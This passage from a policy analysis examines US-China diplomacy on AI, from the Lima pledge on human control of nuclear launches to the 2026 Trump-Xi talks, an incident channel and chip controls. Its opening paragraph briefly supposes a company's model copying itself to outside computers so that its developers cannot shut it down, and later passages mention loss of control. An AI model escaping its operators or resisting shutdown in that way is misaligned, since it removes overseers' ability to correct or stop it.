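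Human control of nuclear use also does nothing about most frontier risk. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is already a human in control, so requiring human control would not help. If a company's model copies itself to outside computers and its developers cannot shut it down, both governments can still be keeping their word about nuclear launches. The pledge is narrow even where an AI system might cause a nuclear war. It covers the decision to use the weapons, but does not clearly cover AI that detects incoming missiles, analyses intelligence or advises a president, so a human could make the final decision on the basis of a machine's false alarm.

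Neither government gave the other a way to check its compliance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the statement was not a formal agreement. To check compliance, inspectors would need access to nuclear command systems, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. Sullivan accepts that AI agreements will be harder to verify than missile agreements, because missiles can be counted and an algorithm's abilities are hard to establish from outside.

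Sullivan answers such objections by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He argues that the Lima statement showed that two rivals can manage a risk together while competing hard, and that it gave them a foundation for work on both nuclear weapons and AI safety. In the 2025 interview he compared such talks to arms control with the Soviet Union, when both sides built up their forces while negotiating over them.

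He has a point about Lima. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes how Xi used the same meeting to attack American export controls. Biden did not relax them, but China agreed to the nuclear statement anyway. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Geneva, in which Beijing would cooperate on AI only in return for chips. The statement may also make it more awkward for either government to automate a launch decision later.

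But "manage" is a strong word for a pledge that probably required neither country to change its plans. By Sullivan's own account, nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The pledge showed that the two countries could agree on a principle, but not whether they could agree on a limit that either would find inconvenient.

McGuire supports the pledge but does not think it can serve as a model for harder agreements. He expects Beijing to refuse limits on frontier AI because they would constrain its development of a technology in which it is trying to catch up. He also suspects that nuclear weapons are the only military field in which either country would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He argues that nuclear talks with the Soviet Union achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

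Other former officials seem to share some of his pessimism. For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven people who had joined official talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. Only two topics scored above 50 percent for feasibility, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The samples are tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing see the nuclear pledge more as an exception than as the start of a series.

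In any case, the most natural next step after Lima concerned military AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed official talks on military AI that would build on the pledge. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, likewise describes the Lima consensus as a red line on the militarization of AI. The two governments reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026, two years after Lima and under another American president.

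Biden's officials left office before they could find out whether the agreement would lead to further work with China on AI. Asked in Lima whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances. During the transition he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue with China, but found that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested".

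## Why did the Trump administration reopen AI talks, and how does it explain Beijing's interest?

The Trump administration held no official AI talks with China until September 2026, twenty months after taking office, although Trump and Xi had agreed to them in Beijing that May. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has done most of the explaining. Around the time of the Beijing summit, he said that talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", and that one aim was for both governments to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He did not say in either remark that Chinese leaders were afraid of frontier AI.

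### Beijing, May

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit of 13 to 15 May refers in its title to "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' readouts and found that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Both governments said they had agreed on "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it.

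China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned AI dialogue on 19 May, four days after the visit ended, when a reporter asked about it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance, so that it served human civilisation and "common welfare". He did not mention non-state actors or any risk, and the purpose he gave for the talks was very different from Bessent's.

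A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the summit had given dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, expressed less certainty about what the new channels would achieve.

Bessent's remark about the US lead could mean that Washington felt safe enough to talk, or that Beijing agreed to talk because it was behind, but neither reading fits the history very well. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva brushed aside loss of control and complained about chips. It was still ahead during the first sixteen months of Trump's term, when the administration wasn't talking to China about AI. Something else must have changed by 2026. Models had become much more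 capable and the two presidents had begun meeting often, but Bessent's explanation doesn't show how much either change mattered to Beijing.

Bessent sounded less relaxed about the US lead a month later. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This is consistent with his earlier confidence, since a country can lead and still worry about being caught. But if losing the race is the biggest risk, then terrorists with powerful models and systems that escape their operators must rank below it, and an administration with those priorities will not give up much of its lead to reduce those risks.

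Asia Times reports that, contrary to Bessent, state media and other commentators in China thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Their main evidence was the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, where China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

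Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue two months before the Shanghai conference, so the 28 partnerships cannot explain that decision. They might explain why Washington followed up, but Reuters had five sources for the September talks by 21 July, only four days after the conference opened, and officials had probably been planning the talks for longer than that. Bessent's June remark is better evidence for the Chinese view than anything that happened in Shanghai.

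In both theories, each side takes the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, and more willingness would only look like more weakness. This makes the theories hard to test, and it also affects how officials interpret what the other side says. An American who thinks Beijing came because it is losing will tend to hear a Chinese warning about uncontrolled AI as an attempt to slow the United States down. By Sullivan's account, the Chinese at Geneva heard American warnings as an attempt to slow China down.

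Some former American officials argue that talks are useful whichever country is ahead, because they give Washington some insight into China's AI programme. This argument is supported by the Geneva talks, where the Americans learned far more about Chinese views of runaway AI than they could have from China's signature at Bletchley. But Chinese officials also learn about the American programme in these meetings, and an insincere delegation might learn as much as a sincere one.

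### Washington, September

The talks planned in July were to cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). By the time of the summit, Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda as well. That is presumably an American concern, given how often Washington accuses Chinese companies of stealing technology, so this time both sides had a trade grievance to raise.

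Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation. He also handles tariffs, farm purchases and investment with China, so his appointment made the same official responsible for AI and the rest of the economic relationship. This probably helped the talks to happen. It also makes China's participation harder to interpret, because Beijing had good reason to keep Bessent happy whatever it thought about AI.

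He met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and focused on creating the incident channel, Berkowitz reports. Some people compared the idea to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. On 26 September, both governments announced the channel and a decision to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

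Beijing left the name "super intelligence" out of its own account of the summit and seems not to have adopted it since. Its foreign ministry printed the phrase in November, but it was reporting what Trump had said.

The bigger disagreement was over what China wanted. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and on the day of his talks with Xi he said that China also wanted to leave AI as it is. At the White House the same day, Xi told him that the two biggest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi-language news report *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

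Both can be true, because Xi could want human control without wanting a new rule to secure it, especially one that Washington helped write. Trump may also have mistaken Chinese complaints about export controls for a general dislike of regulation. Or Xi may have been franker in private. If he told Trump that he did not intend to slow Chinese developers down, Trump's remark is better evidence of China's position than all of Xi's public statements, because Xi had no public audience to impress.

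But Trump had an interest in saying this. He had already decided against new guardrails, and it suited him if China had too. If he had reported that Xi was asking for limits, people would have asked why the United States was refusing. He seems to have meant his remark as good news. It is also the closest any senior American came in 2026 to saying that Beijing did not share the concern about frontier AI.

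Bessent's case for the channel did not depend on China sharing the concern. He said later that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Biden's officials had justified the Geneva talks in nearly the same terms, as a way to avoid miscalculation. A "shared risk" in this sense threatens both countries even if only one government believes in it. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other, each government would want to know quickly whether somebody had ordered the attack. Chinese officials could see the use of a phone line for that and still find talk of runaway superhuman machines somewhat abstract.

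### Shenzhen, November

Bessent gave his fullest account of the talks on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

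The plan to discuss testing was new. Britain had kept China out of the agreement on testing at Bletchley, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was now proposing to compare methods with Beijing. If Chinese officials described how their developers check a model for dangerous abilities, Washington would learn whether those checks cover loss of control, which would be more useful than another declaration. Still, exchanging methods is much easier than letting foreigners test a Chinese model. China could also gain more from the exchange, because American and British institutes have done and published more of this work. Bessent said only that he expected the discussion to happen.

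Six days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

Trump rejected global rules that might control or stifle AI at the APEC leaders' meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also saw harmful elements in the technology that needed careful management. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. He did not specify any guardrail. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the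 contrast when it presents the two leaders as offering opposite approaches. Trump seems to dislike rules that bind everyone but not to mind arrangements between two presidents.

The two governments' accounts of AI at Shenzhen have little in common. The right-hand column below follows the official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026).

| | American officials | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
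| Human control of AI | Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi wants AI to stay under human control |
| Safety risks | Trump says the two leaders agreed that guardrails are good | Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against them |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions | Bessent says that both leaders want humans involved | Not mentioned |
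| Dialogue and incident channel | Bessent says that both are going ahead | Not mentioned, though China announced both in September |

These omissions are not denials, since Chinese readouts of leaders' meetings are short and this one also covered Taiwan, trade, drugs and online fraud. It says the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include AI. But EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account either. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the dialogue's next session was due by November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or counted the leaders' conversation as the session.

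### Humans in military decisions

The day after the summit, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, and they are not equivalent:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
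- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would cover even a single drone choosing a single target, where armies have the most to gain from removing people. The third covers only the start of a major operation, which it is hard to imagine either country launching with no human involved anyway. If the leaders meant the third, they promised about as little as Biden and Xi did in Lima.

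"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima pledge. A person can be involved in a decision by approving it, by watching a screen with the power to interrupt, or by choosing the targets in advance. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list is involved, but most people would not say he is in control.

Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not say what they were. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

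Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the understanding, whereas the official Chinese summary of the Lima meeting included the nuclear sentence. Xi's statement in the Shenzhen readout that AI must always stay under human control is broad enough to include weapons. Bessent may have been reporting a more specific exchange that the Chinese left out, or he may have heard only the general phrase and added the military meaning himself. Reuters judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories, and analysts thought he had gone to Shenzhen to restore his standing after his party lost Congress. His officials therefore had an incentive to present a conversation as an agreement. Until a Chinese official repeats some version of the understanding, it is best treated as an American claim about what Xi said.

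Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, issued a joint declaration the same day, which gave them an obvious opportunity to put something about AI in writing. In its final point, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a timetable. The version printed as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) mentions neither AI nor human control of nuclear use, which two of the three countries had already endorsed. There is not enough evidence to blame China for the omission, since Russia has resisted such language before and could have kept it out.

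### "Dangerous" models and fewer chips

In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military understanding was unrelated to this competition.

Vance had warned in Paris about what authoritarian governments do with AI. Bessent's complaint was about the models themselves, and it bears directly on the aim he had named in May. Many of China's best models are free to download, and a hacker who has downloaded one does not need Beijing's permission to use it. If the two governments were serious about keeping powerful models from non-state actors, the most useful thing China could do would be to hold back its most capable ones. That would be a sacrifice, because open models are a large part of what China offers developing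 countries. None of the public accounts of the September or November meetings mentions such a limit. American officials would learn far more about Beijing's priorities from its agreement to one, or even from a long argument about it, than from its agreement that terrorists are a threat.

The chip controls are the clearest sign of how far the administration trusts China. Officials who trusted Beijing to develop frontier AI carefully would be less anxious to deny it computing power, though they would still have other reasons to do so. Armies and intelligence services also use chips, and Washington would want to limit China's military even if it were sure that Xi feared losing control of AI. Domestic politics may have affected the timing too, since the new restrictions followed spying allegations connected with the chipmaker Nvidia. Beijing called those allegations groundless.

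McGuire, the former Biden official, argues that Beijing uses AI talks to get technology. Two facts are modest evidence against this. Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington had tightened the controls, when he could have dropped the subject in protest. Bessent also said that China was ordering very few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. A government that came to the talks mainly for chips might be expected to buy the ones on offer. But Beijing may be holding out for better chips or keeping orders down to protect its own manufacturers, and a sentence about safety in a readout is an easy way to keep the conversation open.

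Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reporting on the preparations has focused on trade. The two sides still have to agree on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". If AI comes up, a sentence on military decisions in both governments' readouts would settle whether Bessent is right about what Xi agreed to.
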